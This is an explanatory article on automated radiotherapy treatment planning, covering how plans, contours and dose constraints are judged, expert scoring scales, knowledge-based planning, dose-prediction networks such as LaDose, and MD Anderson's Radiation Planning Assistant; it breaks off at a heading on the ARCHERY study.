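# Automated Radiotherapy Plans: Whether They Meet Clinical Standards and Why People Still Adjust Them

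## How a radiotherapy plan is made and judged

Radiotherapy treats cancer with ionising radiation, most often X-ray beams from a machine that rotates round the patient. More than half of people with cancer receive it at some point, according to *Artificial intelligence in radiation treatment planning* (Chow, 2026). Because the beams harm healthy tissue as well as tumour, every patient needs their own treatment plan. The plan sets the angles, shapes and intensities of the beams and shows the dose they are expected to deliver to each point in the body. Dose is measured in grays (Gy), and one gray is one joule of energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. A common course for head and neck cancer gives the tumour 70 Gy in 35 daily sessions, called fractions.

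Software can now do much of this planning. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which manual planning took 33 minutes to two and a half hours and automated methods took 20 seconds to 15 minutes. It is harder to say whether the faster plans are good enough to treat patients. Baroudi and colleagues, many of whom work at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which builds such software, call "clinical acceptability" ill-defined.

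### From scan to approval

For a patient with a tumour of the tonsil, staff first mould a plastic mask that holds the head still, then take a CT scan with the patient in the treatment position. The scan provides the electron densities that the software needs to calculate dose. MRI or PET images, aligned with the CT, help show where the tumour ends and normal soft tissue begins.

Someone then outlines the relevant structures on each slice of the scan. These outlines are called contours, and the target has three nested ones. As *The future of MRI in radiation therapy* explains, the gross tumour volume (GTV) is the tumour visible on the images. The clinical target volume (CTV) adds nearby tissue that may hold microscopic spread. The planning target volume (PTV) adds a further margin because contours are imprecise, patients never lie in exactly the same position twice, organs move, and machines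 have small errors.

A few millimetres of margin can greatly change the volume treated. A spherical tumour 3 cm across has a volume of about 14 cc. Adding a 1 cm margin for microscopic spread makes a CTV of 65 cc. Another 3 mm all round makes a PTV of 92 cc, and 5 mm makes one of 113 cc. Using 5 mm instead of 3 mm therefore increases the volume that must receive full dose by nearly a quarter, and most of the extra is healthy tissue.

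In the United States, *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021) sets out the responsibilities of the radiation oncologist and the planner. The oncologist, the physician in charge, draws the GTV and CTV and writes the prescription. The oncologist may delegate the PTV and the organs at risk (healthy structures whose dose must stay limited, such as the spinal cord) to the planner, with written instructions, but must draw any organ that the scan does not show clearly and must approve every contour. Practice in the British health service is similar. According to NICE's *Resource impact summary report*, oncologists usually draw the targets, while technologists, dosimetrists or therapeutic radiographers may draw the organs.

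The planner, a dosimetrist or a physicist, now turns the oncologist's wishes into dose objectives. These are weighted goals for the optimiser, the program that searches for machine settings. Commonly, each objective adds a penalty equal to its weight times the square of the amount by which the dose misses the goal, and the optimiser looks for the settings with the lowest total penalty. The planner inspects the result, changes the objectives or their weights, and runs the optimiser again.

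*Semi‐automated hippocampal avoidance whole‐brain radiotherapy planning* (Rhee, Perni and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop unusually explicitly, because the team wrote a program to imitate their senior dosimetrists. The program runs 200 iterations, then scales the whole plan so that at least 96% of the PTV receives the prescribed 30 Gy. Next it outlines any spot above 33 Gy, adds an objective to limit the dose there and optimises again. If a healthy structure still exceeds its goal, the program raises the weight on that structure by 20% and repeats.

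The same goals can produce different plans. Konstantinou, Lyraraki and Mazonakis (2026), in *VMAT for Head and Neck Cancer*, replanned 17 patients with the same constraints and changed only technical settings, such as the number of times the beam sweeps round the patient. VMAT is the standard rotating technique, in which the beam changes shape and intensity as it moves. Average coverage of the second target ranged from 93.1% to 97.3% depending on the settings. The effect is modest, with differences under 1% for most organs, but it arises before anyone exercises clinical judgement.

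The planner checks the finished plan against a list, the oncologist reviews the dose and approves the plan, and a physicist checks it independently. One American clinic, which describes its workflow in *Using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, has set its computer system to block treatment unless both the oncologist and the physicist have approved the plan. If the planner cannot meet all the goals, the guideline by Xia and colleagues calls for discussing this with the oncologist, reaching a reasonable compromise, and recording the change in writing. Approved plans therefore routinely miss some of their goals.

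### Two proper plans for one patient

Clinicians judge a plan by looking at the dose slice by slice and at a dose-volume histogram (DVH), which plots a curve for each structure showing what share of it receives at least a given dose. Protocols use specific points on these curves. D95% is the dose that 95% of a structure receives or exceeds, so a PTV with a D95% of 66.5 Gy has 5% of its volume below that dose. For an organ such as the parotid, the large salivary gland in front of the ear, the usual measure is the mean dose.

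Dose constraints are the limits on these numbers. Many protocols have both mandatory constraints, which a plan must meet, and optimal constraints, which it should meet if possible. In the *Driving developments in UK oesophageal radiotherapy through the SCOPE trials* protocol, for example, the mean heart dose should stay below 25 Gy and must stay below 30 Gy. Constraints are not always based on knowledge of what tissue can tolerate. *Preliminary Dose Constraints for Testing Intensity Modulated Proton Therapy* sets the optimal limit one standard deviation looser than the average value of each dose measure, and the mandatory limit two standard deviations looser. Hanna, Patel and colleagues, in *UK Consensus on Normal Tissue Dose Constraints for Stereotactic Radiotherapy*, offer their tables as guidance only, leaving final responsibility with the treating clinician and institution.

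In an example with invented numbers, the patient with the tonsil tumour is prescribed 70 Gy. The PTV measures 120 cc, the nearest parotid measures 25 cc, and they overlap by 5 cc. A planner produces two plans.

| Measure | Constraint | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTV, D95% | at least 66.5 Gy (mandatory) | 68.0 Gy | 66.6 Gy |
| Spinal cord, maximum | below 48 Gy (mandatory) | 42 Gy | 43 Gy |
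| Parotid, mean | below 26 Gy (optimal) | 30.6 Gy | 25.6 Gy |

Plan A treats the overlap like the rest of the target, giving it an average of 69 Gy. A fifth of the gland lies in the overlap, so the overlap contributes 13.8 Gy to the gland's mean dose. The other four fifths would have to average about 15 Gy to keep that mean under 26 Gy, but dose does not fall that steeply so close to the target. Those four fifths average 21 Gy, which brings the gland's mean dose to 30.6 Gy.

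Plan B lets the overlap drop to 60 Gy, which also lowers the dose just beyond it, to an average of 17 Gy. The gland and the target both pass. It is slightly alarming that the target passes because the overlap is only 4.2% of the PTV and D95% ignores how low the dose is in the coldest 5%. An oncologist who suspects tumour cells at that edge would choose plan A, while another who is confident that the edge is only margin might choose plan B to spare the patient a dry mouth. Both plans are acceptable, and the table cannot show which is better.

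Sparing the parotid glands can conflict with treating a target that overlaps them. *A model for predicting the dose to the parotid glands* found mean doses under 26 Gy in every gland that overlapped only a low-dose target, and in 23 of 25 that overlapped an intermediate-dose one. Several glands that overlapped the high-dose target exceeded the 26 Gy limit, and the mean dose tended to rise with the overlap. The limit has a clinical basis. *Toxicity profile and early clinical outcome for advanced head and neck cancer* cites a tolerance of about 25 Gy, linked to long-term saliva production below a quarter of its original level, and calls for a limit of 26 Gy "whenever possible".

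Clinics settle the conflict by ranking their goals. The hospital in *Dosimetric comparison of VMAT standard optimization (SO) and multi‐criteria optimization (MCO)* tries to meet its parotid dose limits only if doing so does not reduce target coverage. DARS, a British trial of radiotherapy designed to protect swallowing, has a more detailed ranking. *Quality assurance of dysphagia-optimised intensity modulated radiotherapy treatment planning* (Tyler, Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) lists the priorities in order: spinal cord and brainstem, the high-dose target, the swallowing muscles, the low-dose target, and finally the parotids. Planners in DARS may underdose part of a target to protect a swallowing muscle.

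That trial also shows that plans can follow the same rules and still deliver different doses. Twenty-four centres planned treatment for the same patient, using supplied tumour and organ contours. Two centres planned twice after changing software, and all 26 final plans complied with the protocol. Each centre chose its own PTV margin. The parotid on the tumour side received a median of 38.0 Gy with a 3 mm margin and 41.7 Gy with 5 mm, while the lower swallowing muscle received 23.4 Gy and 28.5 Gy. But the least-dosed parts of the low-dose target were better covered with the wider margin, and the dose reaching 99% of the target's volume was 35.4 Gy, compared with 31.8 Gy with 3 mm. Tyler and colleagues suggest that centres using 5 mm may have stopped trying to meet an optimal muscle constraint they could not reach and improved coverage instead. They recommend 3 mm where local practice allows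 it.

### Four meanings of "meets clinical standards"

Someone who reports that automated plans meet clinical standards may have run any of four quite different tests.

The simplest test is whether the plan satisfies the protocol's constraints. A computer can check this in seconds and two people will get the same answer, but the answer applies only to that protocol. *Radiotherapy quality assurance in the TROG 12.01 randomised trial* reports that dose criteria vary considerably between trial protocols. Even within one protocol, the result can depend heavily on which criterion is used. *Quality assurance for the EORTC 22071–26071 study* describes 23 sites planning the same case, with three alternative ways to satisfy the parotid recommendation. Seven sites kept the mean dose to a gland below 26 Gy, fifteen kept at least half of a gland below 30 Gy, and one met the third alternative. Baroudi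 and colleagues point out that a DVH also doesn't show where the dose falls, so plans with nearly identical curves can have hot and cold spots in different places.

An expert's willingness to sign the plan is a broader test. Oncologists look at how steeply the dose falls off and where the hot spots lie, and they would notice the cold patch in plan B. The cost is subjectivity, since experts often disagree with one another about the same plan. This judgement can part company with the constraints in either direction. Rhee and colleagues set a goal of less than 5 Gy for the maximum dose to the lens of the eye. Their automated plans averaged 5.75 Gy, yet the reviewing oncologist gave 19 of the 20 the highest possible score. (The paper's abstract has the automated plans meeting every in-house constraint, which is hard to square with its own lens figures.)

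Many studies instead compare the automated plan with the one the clinic used. *Automatic single‐isocenter multiple‐target cranial stereotactic treatment plan optimization via planning system scripting* is a typical recent example. A physicist who knew which plans were automated reviewed them for general soundness, and the rest of the evaluation relied on statistics about dose and complexity. This kind of comparison has the advantage of using real treatments, but outperforming a flawed clinical plan is a limited achievement. In a study by Rhee and colleagues, an oncologist who didn't know the plans' origin judged that 4 of the 20 manual plans needed major edits, although the hospital had approved all 20 and treated patients with them.

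Patients care about outcomes, such as whether the tumour returns and whether they can still swallow, but planning studies seldom measure these. *Can knowledge-based autoplanning keep up with advances in radiotherapy optimization* instead estimates the risk of dry mouth, swallowing trouble and mouth inflammation, using published models that convert dose into a probability of harm. Such estimates can be informative. Baroudi and colleagues describe a re-analysis of a prostate cancer trial in which a model estimated that about 43% of patients had an excess risk of late rectal damage of more than 5%, which better planning might have avoided. However, most of these models depend on the DVH and share its weaknesses, and few take account of the patient's other characteristics.

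Observing outcomes directly is slow and expensive. *TORPEdO* (Thomson, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2022), a British trial comparing proton beams with ordinary radiotherapy for throat cancer, planned for 183 patients and an independent review of every set of contours. One main measure is the share of patients who, a year after treatment, still depend on a feeding tube or have lost at least a fifth of their weight. The trial is large enough to detect a fall in that share from 25% to 7%. A trial comparing automated with manual planning would probably have to detect or rule out a much smaller difference, so it would need many more patients.

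### The five-point scale and where to cut it

Expert review usually produces a score. Baroudi and colleagues recommend a five-point scale from MD Anderson, which reviewers can apply to contours or to whole plans. Rhee and colleagues used it to score one automated and one manual plan for each of their 20 patients, and published the full count of scores.

| Score | Meaning | Automated plans | Manual plans |
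|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Usable as-is | 19 | 4 |
| 4 | Minor edits, optional and mostly a matter of style | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | Minor edits, necessary | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | Major edits; the reviewer would rather start again | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | Unusable | 0 | 0 |

The share of manual plans counted as acceptable depends on the cut-off score. Counting only the 5s, 4 of 20 manual plans (20%) were acceptable. Including the 4s raises the share to 35%, and including the 3s raises it to 80%. The automated plans only rise from 95% to 100%, so lowering the cut-off from 5 to 3 shrinks the software's lead from 75 percentage points to 20. One oncologist at the hospital that wrote the software gave all the scores, which is reason enough to treat the size of the lead with some caution.

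Rhee and colleagues put the cut-off at 3 and, in their discussion, describe every automated plan as acceptable without modification. This contradicts the scale, on which a 3 means the plan must be changed. The automated plan that scored 3 gave the brainstem a maximum of 33.8 Gy against a goal of 33 Gy. The overshoot is small, but the reviewer's score meant the plan needed correction before treatment.

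The scale counts an edit as minor if it takes less time than starting afresh, or if it should have little effect on the outcome of treatment. These criteria can give different answers, since moving one contour off the spinal cord may take thirty seconds and still matter a great deal. Other studies use three or four grades, and ARCHERY, an international study of automated planning, has its own scoring scheme, so 90% acceptability may mean different things in different papers.

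A clinic short of planners could reasonably use a cut-off of 3, because a plan that needs ten minutes of correction still saves most of a day. This measures how often the software produces a useful draft. A cut-off of 4 is needed to measure how often its plans could be used to treat patients without changes.

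## How automated systems draw contours and set doses

Automated planning follows the same order as manual planning. One program draws the contours, a second turns them into dose objectives or a predicted dose, and an optimiser searches for machine settings. Each program relies on data from earlier patients, written rules, or both. If a clinic would have treated those patients differently or written different rules, the automated plan will differ from the one its own staff would have made.

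### Learning to contour from earlier patients

American regulators cleared the first commercial contouring tools in 2008. These tools used atlases, which are scans that an expert has already contoured. The software warps an atlas to line up with the new patient's scan, then transfers the contours. Atlases work well in the brain, where anatomy varies little, and less well after surgery or around a large tumour. Commercial neural networks followed in 2018. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (Buchner, Osuala and colleagues, 2026) reports that atlases and networks built for one narrow task still dominate routine practice.

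Most of the networks are based on a design called U-Net. It shrinks the scan in stages to pick up patterns over a wide area, then restores it to full size, with links between the two halves that preserve fine detail. For each voxel, a small block of the scan, it gives the probability that the voxel belongs to a particular structure, such as the left parotid gland. During training, the program compares this output with the contour a clinician drew on the same scan and adjusts the network to reduce the mismatch. The network learns what a parotid is only from these contours, so if clinicians habitually drew the gland a little too large, the network will too.

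Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Vendor-Pretrained and Custom-Trained Deep Learning Segmentation Models*, separated the effect of the training contours from that of the software. They took a commercial network from RaySearch, where one of them works, and trained the same design again on 30 to 39 MD Anderson patients per model. They then compared both versions with MD Anderson's approved contours for 24 structures in the head and neck, breast and prostate regions. The locally trained version matched significantly better for 14 structures and significantly worse for none.

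The main measure was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume that two contours share, divided by the sum of their volumes. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The widest gap was in one group of armpit lymph nodes, where the vendor's version had a Dice of 0.39 and the local one 0.79. This gap came largely from different definitions of the group, not from a vendor mistake. MD Anderson's contour includes the smaller chest muscle and the nodes in front of it, while the vendor's includes only the vessels behind the muscle.

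In the prostate scans, some patients had a gel spacer between the prostate and the rectum. The vendor's network mislabelled the gel as part of one or the other, probably because its training scans contained no such spacers. The local network handled the gel correctly, but local training can also reproduce outdated practice. The local network's breast contours included the skin and the larger chest muscle, which Chen and colleagues describe as their hospital's former practice, from an older treatment technique.

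### Why targets are harder than organs

According to Buchner and colleagues, organs at risk are mostly visible, so the scan contains nearly everything needed to draw them. One kind of target, the GTV, is also visible, but its edge is often blurred and can look different on CT and MRI. The edge of the other kind, the CTV, does not show on any scan, so the oncologist infers it from the tumour's type and stage, lymph drainage routes, and any earlier surgery. TotalSegmentator, a widely known network that contours 104 structures on CT with an average Dice score of 0.943, does not contour GTVs or CTVs.

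*Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring* (2026) reports systematically larger boundary errors for targets than for organs. It attributes this to the unclear edge between tumour and normal tissue and to disagreement among the people who draw the contours.

Kombat, Grimbergen and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Context*, argue that more scans and larger networks will not solve the problem, because the missing information is not in the scan. The strongest evidence in their review comes from a study of breast CTVs. A network that used only scans had a Dice score of 0.81 on patients from its original dataset, but 0.73 and 0.44 on two groups from elsewhere. A version also given the cancer stage, the type of surgery and the side of the body scored 0.83, 0.82 and 0.84 on the same three groups.

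Another of the thirteen reviewed studies fits the argument less well. Its system drew CTVs for cancer of the nasopharynx, behind the nose, without using clinical notes. Its only hints came from a rough contour that another network had drawn on the same scan. Eight oncologists still judged more than 97% of its CTVs acceptable. However, the test patients came from the same collection of 468 cases as the training patients. A network may not need notes if everyone who drew the contours followed the same conventions.

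Conventions can differ between colleagues, even when they follow the same guideline. At UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, four oncologists were responsible for the CTVs of 373 men who had already had their prostates removed. Balagopal, Morgan and colleagues (2021), in *PSA-Net*, trained a network to identify the oncologist from the scan and the contour, and it was right 87% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 25% of the time, since the test set had 15 patients from each. (Differences between the oncologists' patients may have helped a little, as the network received the scan too.)

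A contouring network trained on the work of four oncologists tends to produce a blend that matches none of their styles exactly. Balagopal and colleagues therefore built one with a separate output branch for each oncologist, which raised the Dice coefficient by an average of 3.4%. To justify copying personal styles, they reported no significant difference in recurrence or severe side effects between the oncologists' patients. That analysis covered only 212 men, who were not randomly assigned to oncologists, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

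### From anatomy to dose objectives

Once the contours are ready, the planner must judge how much each organ can be spared given the patient's anatomy. Knowledge-based planning estimates this from earlier approved plans. The software measures each organ's geometry in those plans, such as its distance from the target and how much the two overlap, and fits a regression that predicts the organ's DVH from that geometry. For a new patient, it takes the same measurements and predicts a band for each organ's DVH. It then places the dose objectives along the lower edge of the band, and the optimiser works towards them.

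In the tonsil example, a fifth of the parotid lay inside the PTV. Suppose a clinic usually chose plans like plan A, and its earlier patients with similar overlap had mean parotid doses between 28 and 32 Gy. The objective for the new patient would be about 28 Gy. At a clinic that usually chose plans like plan B, those earlier doses might range from 24 to 27 Gy, and the objective would be about 24 Gy. The same software would therefore give the optimiser different objectives for the same patient, depending on the clinic.

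*Knowledge-based planning for fully automated radiation therapy treatment planning*, by Chung, Khan and colleagues, describes how a team at MD Anderson prepared such models for ten cancer sites. Dosimetrists first discarded earlier plans that looked poor or unusual. They then removed outliers only if doing so clearly improved the fit, keeping the rest to preserve variety. The models therefore reflect these dosimetrists' judgment about which plans to include.

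Some relationships were weak even after this selection. In the model for cancer of the oesophagus, geometry explained only 38% of the variation in heart dose, because the tumours lay at very different distances from the heart. In practice this did little harm. Seven automated plans missed a heart constraint, but in five of those patients the clinic's own plan had missed it too. In one of the other two, a poor estimate led to a mean heart dose of 21.6 Gy, above the limit of 20 Gy, compared with 19.6 Gy in the clinic's plan.

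The team tried five models from outside, but only the ones for head and neck and for liver gave estimates close to local doses. It replaced the other three, for anorectal, oesophageal and lung cancers, with models built from its own patients' data.

Models also contain a ranking of goals. The liver model gives target coverage such high priority that several plans for tumours close to the chest wall exceeded the dose limits there. The reviewing physician asked for a lower chest wall dose if possible. A clinic that ranks chest wall limits above target coverage would need to change the model's objectives before using it.

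### Scripts that repeat the planner's loop

A planner ordinarily starts from the knowledge-based objectives and keeps adjusting them. Chung and colleagues replaced these manual adjustments with a script of fixed instructions. The script outlines regions of the resulting dose where the first optimisation often fell short, adds objectives for them and runs the optimiser again. The whole-brain program by Rhee and colleagues repeats this cycle more freely. Stanford also has its own planning script.

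A script applies its author's priorities to every patient. If it treats any spot above 33 Gy as a fault, it will keep correcting a plan that another clinic would have approved at 34 Gy, and the corrections may reduce target coverage. A planner may stop adjusting a plan early because the remaining gain looks trivial, or continue because the patient has already lost the other parotid, but a script does either only if someone has written a rule for it.

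General-purpose large language models can also run this loop. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave such models a written account of how physicists adjust a plan, along with five worked cases. The models then read the DVH values after each round and changed the optimiser's settings. Two of them took an average of 16.3 and 9.8 minutes to complete a cervical cancer plan. The priorities come from the written account and the five cases, so another clinic could change them without retraining the model.

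*An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* (2026) describes a system that goes further by letting the physician request changes in words after an automatic planner has produced the first plan. The system does not yet include robust optimisation, which clinical proton planning requires so that plans tolerate small errors in position and beam range.

### Predicting a dose and then reproducing it

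To capture where the dose falls, which a DVH leaves out, many newer systems predict the dose in every voxel, usually with a network related to those that draw contours. The prediction is not yet a plan, because it contains no machine settings and there may be none that would produce it exactly. A second stage, called dose mimicking, searches for the settings that come closest. In its basic form, the optimiser chooses the settings *x* that minimise

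Σᵢ wᵢ (dᵢ(x) − pᵢ)²

where dᵢ(x) is the dose that the settings deliver to voxel *i*, pᵢ is the predicted dose there, and wᵢ is the weight given to that voxel. The sum runs over all voxels. With equal weights, a voxel that misses its prediction by 4 Gy adds sixteen times as much to the total as one that misses by 1 Gy, so the optimiser concentrates on large misses. Someone must choose the weights, and two clinics that start from the same prediction can get different plans by choosing differently.

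The prediction can also be a compromise that nobody wanted. Each patient in the training data usually has one approved plan, although several would have been valid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two clinicians treat patients with the same anatomy. One accepts a cooler target edge and gives the parotid 20 Gy, while the other insists on full coverage and gives it 30 Gy. If both choices are equally common in the training data, predicting a dose of p gives an average squared error of

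½(p − 20)² + ½(p − 30)² = (p − 25)² + 25

Suppose that for the same case, one clinician chooses 20 Gy and another chooses 30 Gy. If each contributed half the training plans, a network trained to minimise squared error will predict 25 Gy, which neither clinician chose. If three quarters of the plans came from the first clinician, it would predict 22.5 Gy.

Averaging also blurs the dose at the target's edge. At a point just outside the target, one valid plan may give 65 Gy and the other 35 Gy. The network predicts 50 Gy there, and similar averages along the edge turn a steep fall in dose into a gradual one. An optimiser that reproduces this gradual fall will give more dose to the healthy tissue beside the target than a good planner would.

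More accurate predictions do not always lead to better plans. In *OpenKBP-Opt*, Babier, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) combined 19 prediction networks from different research groups with four mimicking methods, and used each of the 76 combinations to plan treatment for the same 100 head and neck patients. They ranked the networks by how close their predictions came to a reference dose, then ranked the finished plans the same way. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.62, depending on the mimicking method (1 would mean an identical order).

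This measures closeness to a reference plan rather than clinical quality, and the references were synthetic plans that no hospital had delivered. Babier and colleagues also counted how many clinical criteria each combination met. Better predictors again tended to produce plans that met more criteria, but the best combination used the predictor ranked 16th out of 19. Its plans met 77.0% of the criteria, compared with 69.7% for the reference plans. *The importance of evaluating the complete automated knowledge-based planning pipeline* (2019) suggests how this can happen. If a network consistently predicts too much dose to an organ, an optimiser with a goal of lowering that dose can cancel out the error.

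The mimicking method had a large effect on the balance between covering the tumour and sparing the organs. Babier and colleagues compared the plan and the prediction on up to 107 measures of dose instead of using the basic formula above. Starting from the same predictions, the method that minimised the average miss met the larynx limit in 71.5% of plans and the coverage criterion for the high-dose target in 37.2%. The method that minimised the largest single miss met them in 44.9% and 51.6% of plans.

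Planners can still adjust a plan after mimicking. Babier and colleagues proved that each of their mimicked plans is also an optimal solution to an ordinary planning problem with a particular set of weights. A planner can recover those weights and continue planning from there as usual.

### LaDose

*Learning the Dose Manifold* (Boyer-Chammard, Vauclin and colleagues, October 2026) presented LaDose, a prediction system designed to avoid averaging. The researchers used 900 head and neck VMAT plans that five centres in three countries had delivered between 2018 and 2025: 753 for training, 71 for tuning and 76 for testing.

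LaDose is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. During training, the program adds random noise to real dose distributions and the network learns to remove it. For a new patient, it starts from pure noise and removes it in 20 steps, guided by the scan, the contours and the prescription. The aim is a dose that resembles a single real plan, with its steep edges intact. Earlier diffusion models mostly worked slice by slice because of the amount of computation required. LaDose first compresses the dose 128-fold, so it can handle the whole volume at once.

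The network's median error was 1.18 Gy per voxel, or 1.4–1.8% of the prescribed dose. Boyer-Chammard and colleagues retrained five other networks on the same data and checked seven clinical measures for systematic bias. The table shows the overall error and four of the seven measures. A plus sign means the network predicted a higher dose than the patient received.

| Network | Median error (Gy) | High-dose target, D99% | Brainstem, near-maximum | Spinal cord, near-maximum | Parotids, mean | Biased measures, of 7 |
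|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCNN | 1.40 | −2.43† | −0.21 | −0.58 | −0.07 | 4 |
| C3D | 1.97 | +0.08 | −0.84 | −2.13† | −0.67† | 3 |
| DoseDiff | 1.50 | +0.32† | +2.11† | +1.97† | −0.19 | 6 |
| MD-Dose | 2.18 | −0.15 | +2.63† | +1.70† | +0.91† | 5 |
| MedNeXt | 1.16 | +0.89† | +0.87 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 3 |
| LaDose | 1.18 | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.67 | −0.48 | 0 |

† Significantly different from the delivered dose. All differences are medians in Gy.

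These biases matter because the optimiser uses the predicted dose as its goal. C3D predicts 2 Gy too little for the spinal cord, which may set a goal that no plan can reach. DoseDiff predicts 2 Gy too much, so the resulting plan may spare the cord less than the clinical plan did. The average error does not reveal these biases. DCNN has a smaller average error than C3D, yet it underestimates the dose to the least-dosed part of the target by 2.4 Gy.

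MedNeXt, which is not a diffusion model, was as accurate as LaDose on average error. This can happen because average error does not measure whether a prediction matches a plan that someone would actually choose. In the parotid example, a prediction of 25 Gy is always 5 Gy off, while a prediction of 20 Gy is exactly right half the time and 10 Gy off the other half, so both are off by 5 Gy on average.

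LaDose showed no bias on the clinical plans, but after the team retrained its main network on a public set of head and neck plans, it was biased on three of the seven measures and underestimated the D99% of the high-dose target by 0.80 Gy. MedNeXt was biased on two measures. The public plans came from a single automated planning system and were more uniform than the clinical ones. Boyer-Chammard and colleagues attribute part of LaDose's bias to its compression stage, which they had not retrained.

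#### Settings that trade coverage for sparing

LaDose lets the user adjust the predicted dose without retraining the network. At each step, the network makes several estimates of the dose, first with no patient information, then adding the scan, the targets and the organs in turn. The difference between the last two estimates is what the organ contours contribute. The user can strengthen their effect by multiplying that difference by a larger number, and a separate setting does the same for the targets.

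Raising the organ setting from 1.4 to 4.0, the highest value the team tested, lowered the predicted near-maximum dose to the spinal cord by 0.82 Gy and the mean parotid dose by 0.48 Gy. It also lowered the target's D99% by 0.53 Gy. Raising the target setting from 1.4 to 1.8 added 0.31 Gy to D99% and 0.15 Gy to the parotids. These changes are in the expected direction but very small compared with the 5 Gy difference between plans A and B. A single setting covers all the organs, so the user can't favour the parotids over the spinal cord. Another team has built separate sliders for individual organs.

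#### From the prediction to a plan

LaDose's optimiser, a commercial planning engine, uses a modified mimicking objective. For organs, it penalises a voxel only when the dose exceeds the prediction. For targets, it penalises any departure from the prescribed dose rather than from the prediction. If the prediction for a parotid voxel is 25 Gy and the plan delivers 22 Gy, the modified objective adds no penalty, whereas the basic formula adds 9 times the weight and pushes the dose back up.

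This may explain why the finished plans spared organs better than the clinics' plans did, even though the predicted doses had roughly matched the clinics' doses. In 30 patients, the automated plans gave a median of 2.4 Gy less to the left parotid, 4.1 Gy less to the right, and 3.8 Gy less to the most heavily dosed part of the spinal cord. The D95% of the high-dose target fell by 0.57 Gy, but every automated plan still met its coverage constraint. Boyer-Chammard and colleagues did not test the same optimiser with a different predictor, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to LaDose. Planning took a median of 15.2 minutes, starting from contours the clinics had already drawn.

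#### The blinded review

The team ran a blinded review with one plan for each of the same 30 patients. It used the automated plan for 15 patients, chosen at random, and the delivered plan for the other 15. Three senior oncologists and a senior physicist, from three countries, each reviewed a random 20 of the 30 plans without knowing which were automated. They rated each plan acceptable as is, acceptable after minor editing, or not acceptable. A plan counted as usable unedited only if every reviewer who saw it rated it acceptable as is. Of the 15 plans in each group, 14 automated plans and 1 delivered plan met that standard.

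A single request for a minor edit was enough to fail a plan, so the result does not mean that 14 in 15 treated patients received unusable plans. If three reviewers each had a 40% chance of accepting a plan, independently of one another, all three would accept only about 1 plan in 16. The reviewers disagreed much more about the delivered plans than about the automated ones. Among plans with at least two ratings, all the reviewers chose the same category for 2 of 14 delivered plans, compared with 13 of 14 automated plans.

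At least one reviewer wanted a new plan for four of the delivered plans. The other ten failures came only from requests for minor edits. If plans had failed only when a reviewer wanted a new one, all 15 automated plans and 11 of the 15 delivered plans would have passed, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Some of the disagreement probably reflects local practice. The delivered plans followed the protocols of five centres, and the reviewers may have judged them by the habits of their own centres. The team also recalculated the delivered plans with its own dose software, which may have slightly changed some of the doses the clinics had approved. The two groups also contained different patients, so one group may have had easier anatomy.

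The automated plans' success still stands, because they had to pass the same strict rule. The review is good evidence that these four people liked the automated plans, but much weaker evidence that the delivered plans were poor. Therapanacea, a Paris company with a substantial interest in the work, funded it, employs three of the authors and has a patent pending. The company also took part in the design, analysis, writing and decision to publish.

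### What the physician still draws

MD Anderson built the Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA), a web-based system, for clinics short of staff. A clinic uploads a CT scan and downloads contours and a plan. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Radiotherapy Contouring and Planning to Improve Global Access* (Court, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes two workflows, which differ in when the physician intervenes.

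The one-step workflow is for simpler treatments, such as whole-brain radiotherapy, breast cancer radiotherapy after mastectomy, and cervical cancer radiotherapy with four fixed beams. The physician chooses the target and dose, the system produces the contours and the plan in a single run, and the physician then edits and reviews the result. For the most basic cervical plans, the system contours the pelvic bones and shapes the beams from those landmarks without outlining the target, so the physician has to notice when a tumour extends beyond the usual landmarks.

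For VMAT, the RPA works in two steps because the dose follows the target closely, so a wrong contour would affect the whole plan. It first draws the contours, then produces a plan only after the physician has reviewed, edited and approved them. For cervical cancer, it drafts the targets itself. For head and neck cancer, the physician first selects which lymph node regions to treat, and the RPA contours those regions and the organs. The physician must draw the GTV and the highest-dose CTV because the RPA cannot yet contour the GTV well enough.

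The tonsil patient's oncologist would therefore still draw the 70 Gy target by hand, which would determine how far it overlaps the parotid. If two oncologists drew that edge a few millimetres apart, the overlap would differ and the same planning software would produce different plans.

A second algorithm independently checks the system's organ contours, on the theory that two different methods are unlikely to fail in the same way. It does not check the targets. Court and colleagues reason that differences in targets probably reflect treatment philosophy rather than error. This is sensible, but it leaves the physician as the main safeguard against an incorrect target. The clinic must also recalculate the dose in its own planning system to confirm that the plan is correct for its machine.

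Despite this local work, many of the preferences in an RPA plan come from elsewhere. Most outside reviewers accepted its contours with minor edits or none, but their style comes from the original training data and did not suit everyone. The head and neck dose model came from Washington University, and Chung and colleagues adjusted its objectives in Houston. Cancer centres in South Africa now use the RPA to treat patients, so a plan there can combine a target drawn by the local oncologist with another hospital's preference for how much to spare the parotid.

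## The case that automated plans already meet the standard

Hospitals approve manual plans that miss some of their goals, and other experts who review those plans often want changes. Supporters of automated planning can therefore argue that the software, even with flaws, already meets the standard that hospitals apply to their own staff if experts accept its plans at least as often as manual ones.

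Supporters are also thinking of the patients who never get a plan. In *ARCHERY*, Aggarwal, Court and colleagues (2023) report that only 10% of patients in low-income countries and 40% in middle-income countries have access to radiotherapy. They name the shortage of specialist staff as the biggest barrier and cite an estimate that by 2035 the world will need another 30,000 radiation oncologists and 22,000 medical physicists.

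### ARCHERY's test in six hospitals

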